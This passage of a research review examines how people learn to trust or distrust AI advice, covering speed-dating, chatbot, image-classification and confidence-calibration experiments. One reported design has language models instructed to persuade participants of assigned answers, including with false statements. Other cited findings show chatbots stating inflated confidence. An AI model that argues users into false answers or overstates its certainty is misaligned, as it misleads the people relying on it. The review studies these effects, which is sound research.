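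In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, most people followed the model more after learning that it had done better than they had. The feedback screen showed both accuracies as percentages, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to work out from 15 separate results whether they or the model had done better. This may explain part of the difference, though no experiment has compared the two formats directly.

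Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with Dietvorst's 2015 findings because, as Logg and colleagues note, the 2015 paper concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. They add that others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. In Dietvorst's Study 1, people who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model (3.0) than in themselves (2.7).

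A study's result also depends on what the alternative to the algorithm is. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, although this comparison is between separate studies. The result also depends on whether people must accept or reject the algorithm as a whole. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) let people adjust each answer instead. The participants in its two experiments (800 and 711 people) estimated how likely couples were to want a second date, saw an AI system's estimate and revised their own. Some learned the true outcome after each couple.

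These participants saw the AI's misses one by one, much as Dietvorst's had, but their weight of advice rose by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each experiment. They could move their estimate for each couple part of the way towards the AI's, while Dietvorst's participants had to let the algorithm make all ten forecasts or none. The AI's mistakes were also less obvious, because an estimate of 70% is not clearly wrong when a couple decides against a second date. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so they were right to move towards it, but Ahn and colleagues found only modest effects on the accuracy of their final estimates.

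### Five conversations with a chatbot

Unlike these models, a chatbot can argue for its answer, which might make its mistakes harder to notice. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how accurate a chatbot is over five conversations. In each of their four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

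The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, using false statements if it wished. The first four conversations established its track record: a helpful assistant argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed assistant in two and an unhelpful assistant in none. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, so the share of people who then adopted its answer is a switch fraction, measured on a single question.

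The table gives this share for each group. "Feedback" means that participants learned the right answer after every conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Final question | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | participant unsure, advice right about half the time | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, chatbot | participant unsure, advice right about half the time | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
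| 3, chatbot | participant sure and right, advice always wrong | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, chatbot | participant sure and right, advice always wrong | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | participant sure and right, advice always wrong | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | participant sure and right, advice always wrong | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, chatbot | participant sure, advice right about half the time | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
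| 4, another person | participant sure, advice right about half the time | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

According to the paper's summary, people given feedback trusted helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they trusted helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures cover only the last of five conversations in Experiment 3, one of four experiments, and about 200 of its 420 participants.

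People who received feedback learned from the assistant's track record. But in Experiment 1, 61% still gave in to an assistant that had been wrong all four times. Their average confidence on the final question was only 21 out of 100, so they may have felt they had no better basis for an answer. In Experiment 3, where average confidence on the final question was 95, only 21% gave in to the unhelpful assistant.

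The 67% who followed the helpful assistant in Experiment 3 all gave up a correct answer, but this was a sensible response to what they had seen. The feedback had just shown them that two of their four confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had been right on all four. Across the experiments, answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were also right only 55% of the time.

The formulas from the previous section show roughly what participants should have concluded. Suppose a participant starts out believing that the assistant is right two times in three, and this belief is worth three cases. After four right answers, believed accuracy should be (2 + 4) / (3 + 4), or 86%. If the participant's own confident answers are right 55% of the time, they should expect the assistant to be right in 83% of disagreements. After four wrong answers, they should expect it to be right in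 only 25%. People who learn correctly from a good record are therefore more likely to follow wrong advice if the assistant later becomes less accurate.

Reliance was already high before the assistant had a track record. In Experiment 1, people who disagreed with the assistant in the first conversation adopted its answer 80% of the time in the helpful group, 77% in the mixed group and 56% in the unhelpful group. By the fourth conversation, these figures were 95%, 54% and 35%. Without feedback, reliance did not change systematically in Experiment 2. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. The evidence that people lose trust is stronger than the evidence that they don't gain it, because an adoption rate that starts at 80% has little room to rise. In one exploratory comparison in Experiment 4, though, a helpful record raised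 the rate from 74% to 90%.

#### Hints and human advisers

Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only one line from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people and these hints persuaded 17%, so the chatbot's arguments mattered. But people learned from the track record in both cases. With feedback, a helpful record multiplied the odds of following the assistant by about eight in conversations and about five for hints, a difference that could be due to chance. People may therefore learn how reliable a chatbot's answers are much as they would learn how reliable a barometer is. However, the groups were small, and a second measure, the change in confidence, suggests a difference. The record's effect on confidence was about twice as large in conversations (37 percentage points) as with hints (18 points), a difference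 that was only just significant.

In Experiment 4, 263 people received advice from either a chatbot or another participant. Across all five conversations, their final answers matched the chatbot's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations that began in agreement, so they are closer to agreement fractions than to switch fractions. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the gap was wider, at 83% against 50%.

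This doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or a chatbot, although 94% of those with a chatbot identified it correctly afterwards. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, who had to defend an assigned answer that about half the time contradicted their own. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. A human expert who chose which side to argue might have done much better.

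A good record helped the chatbot much more than it helped the human advisers. Participants thought that helpful humans and helpful chatbots had made mistakes about equally often, but only the chatbots gained a reputation for reliability. The human advisers may have undermined their record with poor explanations. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. Alternatively, people may expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, so they may treat a machine's past performance as a better guide to its future performance. This would also fit Dietvorst's finding that seeing mistakes reduced people's confidence in a model but mostly not in human forecasters.

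#### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

People could learn a chatbot's accuracy without feedback if false claims were less convincing than true ones. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling the first and last conversations from their experiments, where the assistant's track record could not distort the comparison. Chatbots persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. In the fitted model, this advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. People who ask a chatbot about something they don't know are therefore almost as likely to be persuaded by a false claim as by a true one.

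People who resisted a false claim did not become more sceptical of the chatbot that made it. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback adopted the chatbot's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But in the final conversation, they followed the unhelpful chatbot at least as often as the helpful one. In Experiment 2, participants without feedback reported that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, yet they followed both equally. Participants seem to have noticed some errors but to have needed confirmation before acting on them.

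#### How far the results extend

These experiments differ from everyday use in ways that could make people either more or less likely to follow wrong answers. A chatbot instructed to persuade people probably convinces more of them of a wrong answer than one that gives it by mistake. Participants also earned nothing for being right, so they had little reason to check. On the other hand, they saw four wrong answers in a row, each exposed immediately, which is a much clearer warning than most users get. People probably learn more slowly from scattered errors that they discover weeks later than participants did in Experiment 1.

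The first three experiments used students at one American university and GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Experiment 4 used GPT-5 and American adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from students. The researchers also chose the discussion questions so that participants had initially got about half of them wrong, which is unusual for topics that people feel sure about.

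### Agreement as a substitute for the truth

People who never learn the correct answers can still compare a system's answers with their own. Lu and Yin tested whether people do this. They asked 301 participants to predict the outcomes of 30 speed dates with a model's advice, and never told them which predictions were right. A pilot study had identified dates on which most people confidently made the same prediction. The first part of the experiment used 20 of these dates, and the majority was right about 14 and wrong about 6.

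Each participant worked with one of three models. Each model was right on 14 of the 20 dates, but the 14 dates differed between models.

| Agreement with the majority | Right where the majority was right (of 14) | Right where the majority was wrong (of 6) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 0 | 70% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 70% |
| 40% | 8 | 6 | 70% |

Participants whose model agreed with them more thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable. People tended to be unsure about the last ten dates, for which all three models made the same predictions. Participants whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. Reliance rose with agreement both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

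The table shows how this rule can mislead a user who always makes the majority's prediction. The first model agrees with the user on all 20 dates, so it seems perfect, but it makes the same six errors and can't correct any of them. The third model agrees on only 8 dates, so it seems less accurate than a coin toss, but it is right on all six dates that the user gets wrong. A user who judges by agreement would therefore choose the first model and reject the third, which could have corrected their errors.

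Agreement is a better guide when the user and the system make their errors independently. If the user is right with probability p and the system with probability q, then on yes/no questions

share of answers on which they agree = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 60% accurate system on 58% of questions and with a 90% accurate system on 82%, so a few dozen cases are enough to tell the two systems apart. A user who is right only 55% of the time, like the confident participants in the chatbot experiments, will agree with the first system on 51% of questions and with the second on 54%, and would need thousands of cases to notice the difference. Agreement is therefore most useful for judging a system's accuracy when the user knows the subject well, but these users need the system's help least.

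People seem to stop judging a model by how often it agrees with them once they learn its accuracy. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 dates. This figure then affected how often people followed the model, and the earlier level of agreement no longer had a detectable effect. In a third experiment, people relied on the model less after disagreeing with it on answers they were confident about, but only if they had otherwise agreed with it mainly on such answers.

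The agreement rule may also explain why nobody learned without feedback in the chatbot experiments. Jones and colleagues arranged the first four conversations so that every assistant agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, whatever its accuracy. Anyone who judged the assistants by agreement would therefore have found them equally good. The discussions covered questions participants had felt confident about. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot that was always wrong would keep contradicting people on things they know well, and they would probably notice. The experiments show what happens when people have neither feedback nor useful information from agreement, a situation that is more likely on unfamiliar topics.

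### Which errors affect beliefs most

Under the updating formula in the previous section, a user's estimate of a system's accuracy depends only on how many answers were right and how many were wrong. If a system gets 13 out of 14 cases right, users should arrive at the same estimate whichever case it gets wrong. This holds if all cases are alike and the system doesn't change. If either condition fails, users have good reason to give some errors more weight than others.

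AI systems can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. An error on an easy task may still seem especially worrying, because a person who can't add two-digit numbers would not be trusted with calculus. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They paid a randomly drawn price if it was no higher than their bid, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

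More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two earlier studies that Anthis and colleagues cite did find that people thought a system was less accurate after errors on easy tasks. In the diagram experiment, errors on easy diagrams also lowered people's general expectations of AI on a questionnaire. The researchers suggest that the clarity of the error pattern may be what matters. Participants could notice that the tool failed on simple diagrams as easily as that it failed on complex ones, so either pattern made it predictable.

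The bids also changed surprisingly little. For someone who cares only about average earnings, a bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent reward implies a 54% chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. These implied chances differ by 12 percentage points, while the accuracy the two groups observed differed by 40 (90% and 50%). Some of this gap may come from participants' dislike of risk and doubts about writing a good description themselves. The gap also resembles the earlier finding by Biswas and colleagues that people revise their beliefs about an assistant only about half as far as they should.

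#### Correcting a system's mistakes

Many systems let users mark or correct errors, so users spend more time on wrong answers than on right ones. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) examines whether this changes how accurate the system seems. In the first experiment, 107 people checked a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. It was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, and others also had to fix the boxes.

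Participants who fixed the boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. Their trust ratings were not significantly lower, and the difference in their accuracy estimates narrowly missed significance, although the paper's summary presents both as established effects. An earlier version of the experiment had found both effects. Telling participants that the system was learning from their corrections made no detectable difference. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have spent time correcting them.

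In all groups, estimates of the system's accuracy fell from the first round to the third, even though its accuracy stayed the same. In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, participants checked whether a system had correctly sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and some also changed its list of the most relevant words. This time, estimates rose over the three rounds, although the system's accuracy was again 80% throughout. Changing the word list had no detectable effect on the estimates.

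The researchers think this is because a missed face is plainly an error, while the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. The experiments can't confirm this, because only the text system showed reasons for its answers. They do show that beliefs about accuracy can drift even when people can check every answer themselves. Participants in all three experiments had shown they could tell right results from wrong ones, so they had trouble keeping count.

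#### Early and late errors

An early error may create a bad first impression, while a late one is fresher in memory. In one study of robots, failures at the end of a task reduced trust most, but in another, severe errors at the beginning did. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both the timing and the severity of errors with 364 people. Participants watched a system check 14 images, either for military security risks or for content harmful to children on social media. Most saw one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point, and the rest saw no errors.

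Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military setting, a severe final error reduced trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. There were no significant differences in the social media setting, though some participants who saw a severe error first said their opinion of the system had improved as it got the remaining images right.

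Giving more weight to recent errors makes sense if a system may have changed, for example after an update or when it meets a new kind of case. But a single error in 14 images is weak evidence of such a change, and participants had no other reason to suspect one. The averages also make the result look more certain than it is. Freel and colleagues had only about 23 participants in each of 16 conditions, and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant when they left out participants who had seen no errors. They asked about trust immediately after the last image but did not measure whether people would follow the system's next classification. A late error may therefore lower a trust rating for a few minutes without changing how people use the system afterwards.

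## How confident the system sounds and how confident the user is

A system that is right 80% of the time may be almost sure to be right on one question and little better than chance on the next. Average accuracy hides this difference, but many systems also give each answer a confidence score, which estimates the chance that it is right. When users disagree with the system, they have to weigh its confidence against their own. The earlier formula for disagreements on yes/no questions also works for a single case if p and q are the user's and the system's chances of being right about that case. But it only leads to the right choice if the user's confidence and the system's confidence accurately reflect those chances.

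### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

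A system can have one property without the other. The two imaginary systems below each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| System | Confidence on the 80 right answers | Confidence on the 20 wrong answers | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |
| B | 99% | 90% | 97.2% | 1 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help users decide which answers to reject. System B is badly overconfident. A user who trusts its 90% scores will accept all 20 wrong answers, but one who has learned that 90% is a bad sign for this system can reject them all.

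Developers can often repair calibration afterwards by converting the scores. For System B, they could replace 99% with 100% and 90% with 0%. No conversion could separate System A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score. Li and Steyvers note that better sensitivity usually requires changing the system's design or training.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, uses two measures of miscalibration. The simpler one is average confidence minus accuracy, which is 17.2 percentage points for System B. In this measure, overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. To reduce this problem, the second measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result depends on the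 width of the bins. With ten bins of equal width, all of System B's answers fall into the top one and the error is 17.2 points. With bins narrow enough to separate 90% from 99%, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 90 = 18.8 points.

### What informative confidence is worth

Li and Steyvers tested whether a less accurate AI can help people more if its confidence is more informative. Each of their 110 participants worked with one of five AIs. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds, judged which of four colours had the most dots, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own before learning the right answer. The last column of the table applies the researchers' formula, explained below, to a user who is right 55% of the time.

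| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Participants' accuracy before advice | Participants' accuracy after advice | Accuracy predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People with the 55% AI did as well as those with the best of the 66% AIs, and clearly better than those with the other three. To see how this is possible, suppose the 55% AI's confidence separates its right and wrong answers perfectly. The user can then accept the 55% that are right and use their own judgement for the other 45%. If they get 55% of those right, their total is 55% + 0.45 × 55%, or about 80%. If a 66% AI's confidence is uninformative, the user can't use it to pick out errors. A user who is less accurate than this AI and equally unsure of every answer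 can do no better than accept all its answers and score 66%.

The full theory comes from signal detection. It assumes that the AI's confidence scores, converted to log-odds, form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. The AUC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a d of about 3.3. The user follows the AI whenever its confidence is above a switch point, at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the user. If the user is right with probability c and the AI with probability θ, then

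accuracy with advice = c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(c) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2

where logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)]. The first part of the sum covers cases where the user keeps their own answer and is right, and the second covers cases where the user follows the AI and it is right.

With three of the AIs, participants scored two to four points below the prediction, which is unsurprising because the formula assumes that users know exactly what each confidence score means. With the other two, they did slightly better than predicted, perhaps because the formula also assumes that users are equally unsure about every question, while participants could tell some easy rounds from hard ones.

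Only 21 to 23 people used each AI, and they had 100 chances to learn how informative its scores were, far more than most users get. The theory is also limited to users who know something about the subject. Others have no useful judgement to fall back on, so the most accurate AI is always best for them. Developers may also seldom have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test, the more accurate ones usually had more informative confidence too (a correlation of 0.84).

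### Whether users act on confidence scores

People may not use confidence scores in this way when they also have accuracy figures. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task and showed them the model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and a confidence score beside every prediction. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy, shown on a feedback screen after 20 dates, was 55% or 95%. The confidence scores were all between 50% and 80% for some participants and all between 80% and 100% for others. After each final answer, participants estimated the chance that the model was right, and the study averaged these estimates to measure their believed accuracy.

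The table shows the effects on the last 20 dates, for which every participant saw the same predictions. Each figure is the difference between the higher and lower groups, in standard deviations.

| What differed | Believed accuracy | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher or lower confidence scores | 0.56 | none detectable | none detectable | none detectable |
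| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores changed what people said about the model's accuracy more than either accuracy figure did, but had no detectable effect on how often people followed the model. The pattern was similar before feedback. Among people whose model got 55% of the first 20 dates right, higher confidence scores raised believed accuracy by about 7 percentage points, although the predictions were identical. Any effect on switching was too small to establish. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised believed accuracy by only 2.7 points but raised the switch fraction by 5.5 points.

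Rechkemmer and Yin suggest several reasons why a higher confidence score might raise people's belief in a prediction without making them more likely to follow it. People may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They may also have based their answer to the belief question on the confidence score, because both were numbers between 0 and 1 and described almost the same thing. People may also switch to the system's prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold. Someone who switches at 75% will not act differently if a higher score raises their belief from 65% to 72%.

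The design of the speed-dating study also gave people little reason to act on the confidence scores. For three of the four models, confidence was only weakly correlated with whether a prediction was right (0.18 to 0.28), and participants never learned which predictions were right. Li and Steyvers's participants could find out how informative the scores were, and they used them. Each person in the speed-dating study also saw scores from only one range, so the experiment shows that people don't follow a model more when its scores are generally high. It provides less evidence about whether people follow the same model more on its higher-confidence predictions, and Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier experiment in which people did trust a model more when its confidence was high.

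### When the two confidences don't fit together

Even a perfectly calibrated AI can mislead a sensible user if its confidence relates to the user's own in the wrong way. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, showed this with 703 people who each played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, and the computer then drew one card from the pile at random. They guessed its colour and rated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess.

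Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance of red for two equally common kinds of pile, one with 75% red cards and one with 45%. Its confidence is calibrated because 60% of the cards are red on average. In one group, the researchers picked the 21 visible cards so that the redder pile looked less red than it was and the other pile looked redder. Participants who felt surest of red were therefore often looking at the pile with fewer red cards. In this group, leaning towards red when both their own confidence and the AI's were higher could lead participants to the wrong colour, even though it is a sensible way to decide.

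The researchers measured this misfit as the largest fall in the true chance of red when neither the system's confidence nor the participant's fell. It was 0.20 in this group, 0.06 in a group that saw random cards, and 0.10 in a group where the visible cards exaggerated the difference between the piles. Participants whose first guess was not the best one ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the other two groups than in this one.

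In a fourth group, the researchers adjusted the AI's confidence using data on earlier players' confidence. This reduced the misfit from 0.20 to 0.12, but people ended on the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The game shows that calibration alone does not guarantee useful advice. The researchers created the misfit by choosing which cards to reveal, so the game can't be used to estimate how often doctors or other experts face this problem.

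### What chatbots know and what users think they know

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so users have to infer confidence from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these inferences with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer while producing it. They recorded this probability for each question, then had the model explain its answer. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In one of the researchers' examples, the internal confidence is 46% and the reader's estimate is 95%.

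The study had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They overestimated how often the answers were right, and their judgments distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey to readers.

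In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length (short, medium or long) and in how much confidence the opening words expressed (low, medium or high). People believed confident wording more than hesitant wording, and long explanations more than short ones, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the wording matched the system's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

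The choice of questions probably accounts for some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers who expected an AI to be right about two times in three, as participants in the face-photograph experiment did, would have overestimated these models even before reading their explanations. This objection doesn't apply to the effect of length, which was measured by comparing explanations of different lengths.

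#### How overconfident current models are

Hesitant wording can help users only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, and this varies between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares the confidence that AI models state with how often they answer research questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence of 90% or more on almost every answer. Its confidence on these answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. The confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to its actual accuracy when the evidence was easy to use, but the model was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

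When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave five answers a confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of them were wrong, so lower confidence was a useful warning when it appeared. But the model gave 22 other wrong answers a confidence of 90% or more.

Calibration on mathematical proofs also varies widely between models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the expected calibration error was 12 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 13 for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 27 points for Gemini 3, even though that model was the second most accurate in the test. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest level of confidence, its accuracy was within 1 point of what that level implied. Confidence near 100% can therefore be nearly accurate for one model and task but far too high for another.

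Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. The training raised average accuracy by about 4 percentage points but average calibration error by about 13. The researchers also presented the same answers either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answers appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. A user who asks a chatbot how sure it is of its last answer may therefore get an especially inflated figure.

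### Users' confidence in themselves

Users are often overconfident too. In the chatbot experiments, participants were right on only 55% of the answers they felt at least 90% sure of. The table combines this figure with the 98% and 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol to show how overconfidence on each side affects a disagreement over a yes/no question. Each entry is the chance that the system is right, assuming the user's and system's errors are independent. The table is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tasks.

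| | System is right 98% of the time, as stated | System is right 82% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| User is right 90% of the time, as they believe | 84% | 34% |
| User is right 55% of the time | 98% | 79% |

If only the system is overconfident, the user should keep their own answer, even though the system's stated confidence is higher. If both are overconfident, the errors nearly cancel out, and the user should switch to the system's answer. A user who learns to discount the system's confidence but not their own would therefore make worse decisions in this example.

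#### Confidence and the weight people give to advice

The face-photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues shows how these two beliefs relate to what people do. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to the AI's recommendation. In their model, a recommendation of "over 21" means that the chance that the person pictured is over 21 should be at least some minimum, such as 70%. Participants who already think the chance is higher keep their estimate, while those who think it is lower move part of the way to the minimum. The AI weight is the fraction of that distance they move. With a minimum of 70%, someone who starts at 30% and has an AI weight of 0.34 moves up by 0.34 × 40 points, to about 44%.

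The average AI weight was 0.34. Each percentage point of believed AI accuracy was associated with a 0.0034 increase in AI weight, and each point of confidence in one's own first answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 0.0028 decrease. Someone who thinks the AI is 20 points more accurate than another person does, and is 20 points less confident in their own answers, has an expected AI weight about 0.12 higher (0.068 + 0.056), which is over a third of the average. Both relationships are clearly larger than chance would explain. But participants answered the survey after the task, so people who had mostly kept their own answers may have inferred from this that they were confident.

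When the assistant recommended "over 21", participants who had been unsure about the person's age changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule implies, while those who had been confident the person was under 21 changed theirs more. The assistant recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21. A participant who knew these rates should have raised a 45% estimate that the person was over 21 to 69%, and a 2.5% estimate to 7%, if the participant's errors and the assistant's were independent. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved by just 8 percentage points on average, while those who started at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%.

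People therefore changed their estimates too little when they were unsure and too much when they claimed near certainty. The large changes may have been sensible, because people's first answers were often wrong and many of their extreme estimates were probably too extreme. If the AI's disagreement reminded them of this, they were right to change their estimates more than their stated confidence would justify. The small changes are harder to defend, because someone near 50% has little information of their own to weigh against the AI's.

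#### People who overrate their own skill

The assistant in this experiment was more accurate than 98.4% of participants on their first answers and 91% on their revised answers, so nearly everyone would have gained by following it more. Yet half of the participants rated their confidence in their first answers at 78 or higher out of 100. The scale measured how confident they felt, so a rating of 78 doesn't show that they expected to be right 78% of the time.

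Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked more directly whether people thought they were better than the AI. Their 373 participants judged whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. For each account, they saw a supposed AI lie detector's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), then gave their own on the same scale. The AI verdicts were right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other, and the researchers told each group its figure.

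At the end, participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better), with a midpoint of 5.5. The average was 6.5 for those with the 54% AI and 6.0 for those with the 89% AI. Many earlier studies have found that untrained people detect lies no better than chance, so people with the 89% AI had little reason to rate themselves as its equals. Those who rated themselves more highly also departed further from the AI's verdicts (a correlation of 0.34).

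These departures made participants less accurate when they used the 89% AI. On its own, that AI scored a true account higher than a false one in 90% of pairs, while participants did so in only 76%. The 54% AI did so in 54% of pairs and the participants who used it in 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Loconte and colleagues also found that people departed further from the AI's accusations of lying when the AI was more confident. They conclude that people reject confident accusations, but the scale alone could produce much of this pattern. A participant who always answers +10, ignoring the AI, is 15 points from an accusation scored −5 and 55 points from one scored −45. When the AI judged an account to be true, how far people departed from its judgment did not vary with its confidence. People's general tendency to believe others, which the researchers also discuss, could explain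 both results.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Users who are unsure can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

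In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups could ask for advice on each question. In the fifth, which the paper calls Study 4, the advice appeared automatically. When there were stakes, each right answer earned 10 cents, each wrong answer cost 10 cents, and saying "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Study | Stakes | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI |
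|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When nothing was at stake, people with access to AI advice were right about a third as often as those without it (9.2% versus 27.5% across Studies 2 to 4). They gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the advice must have replaced some answers that they would otherwise have got right.

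Study 2 also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or stakes, average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of answers were right, so on average people judged their own knowledge well. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 but only 10% of answers were right, so the advice made people far too confident.

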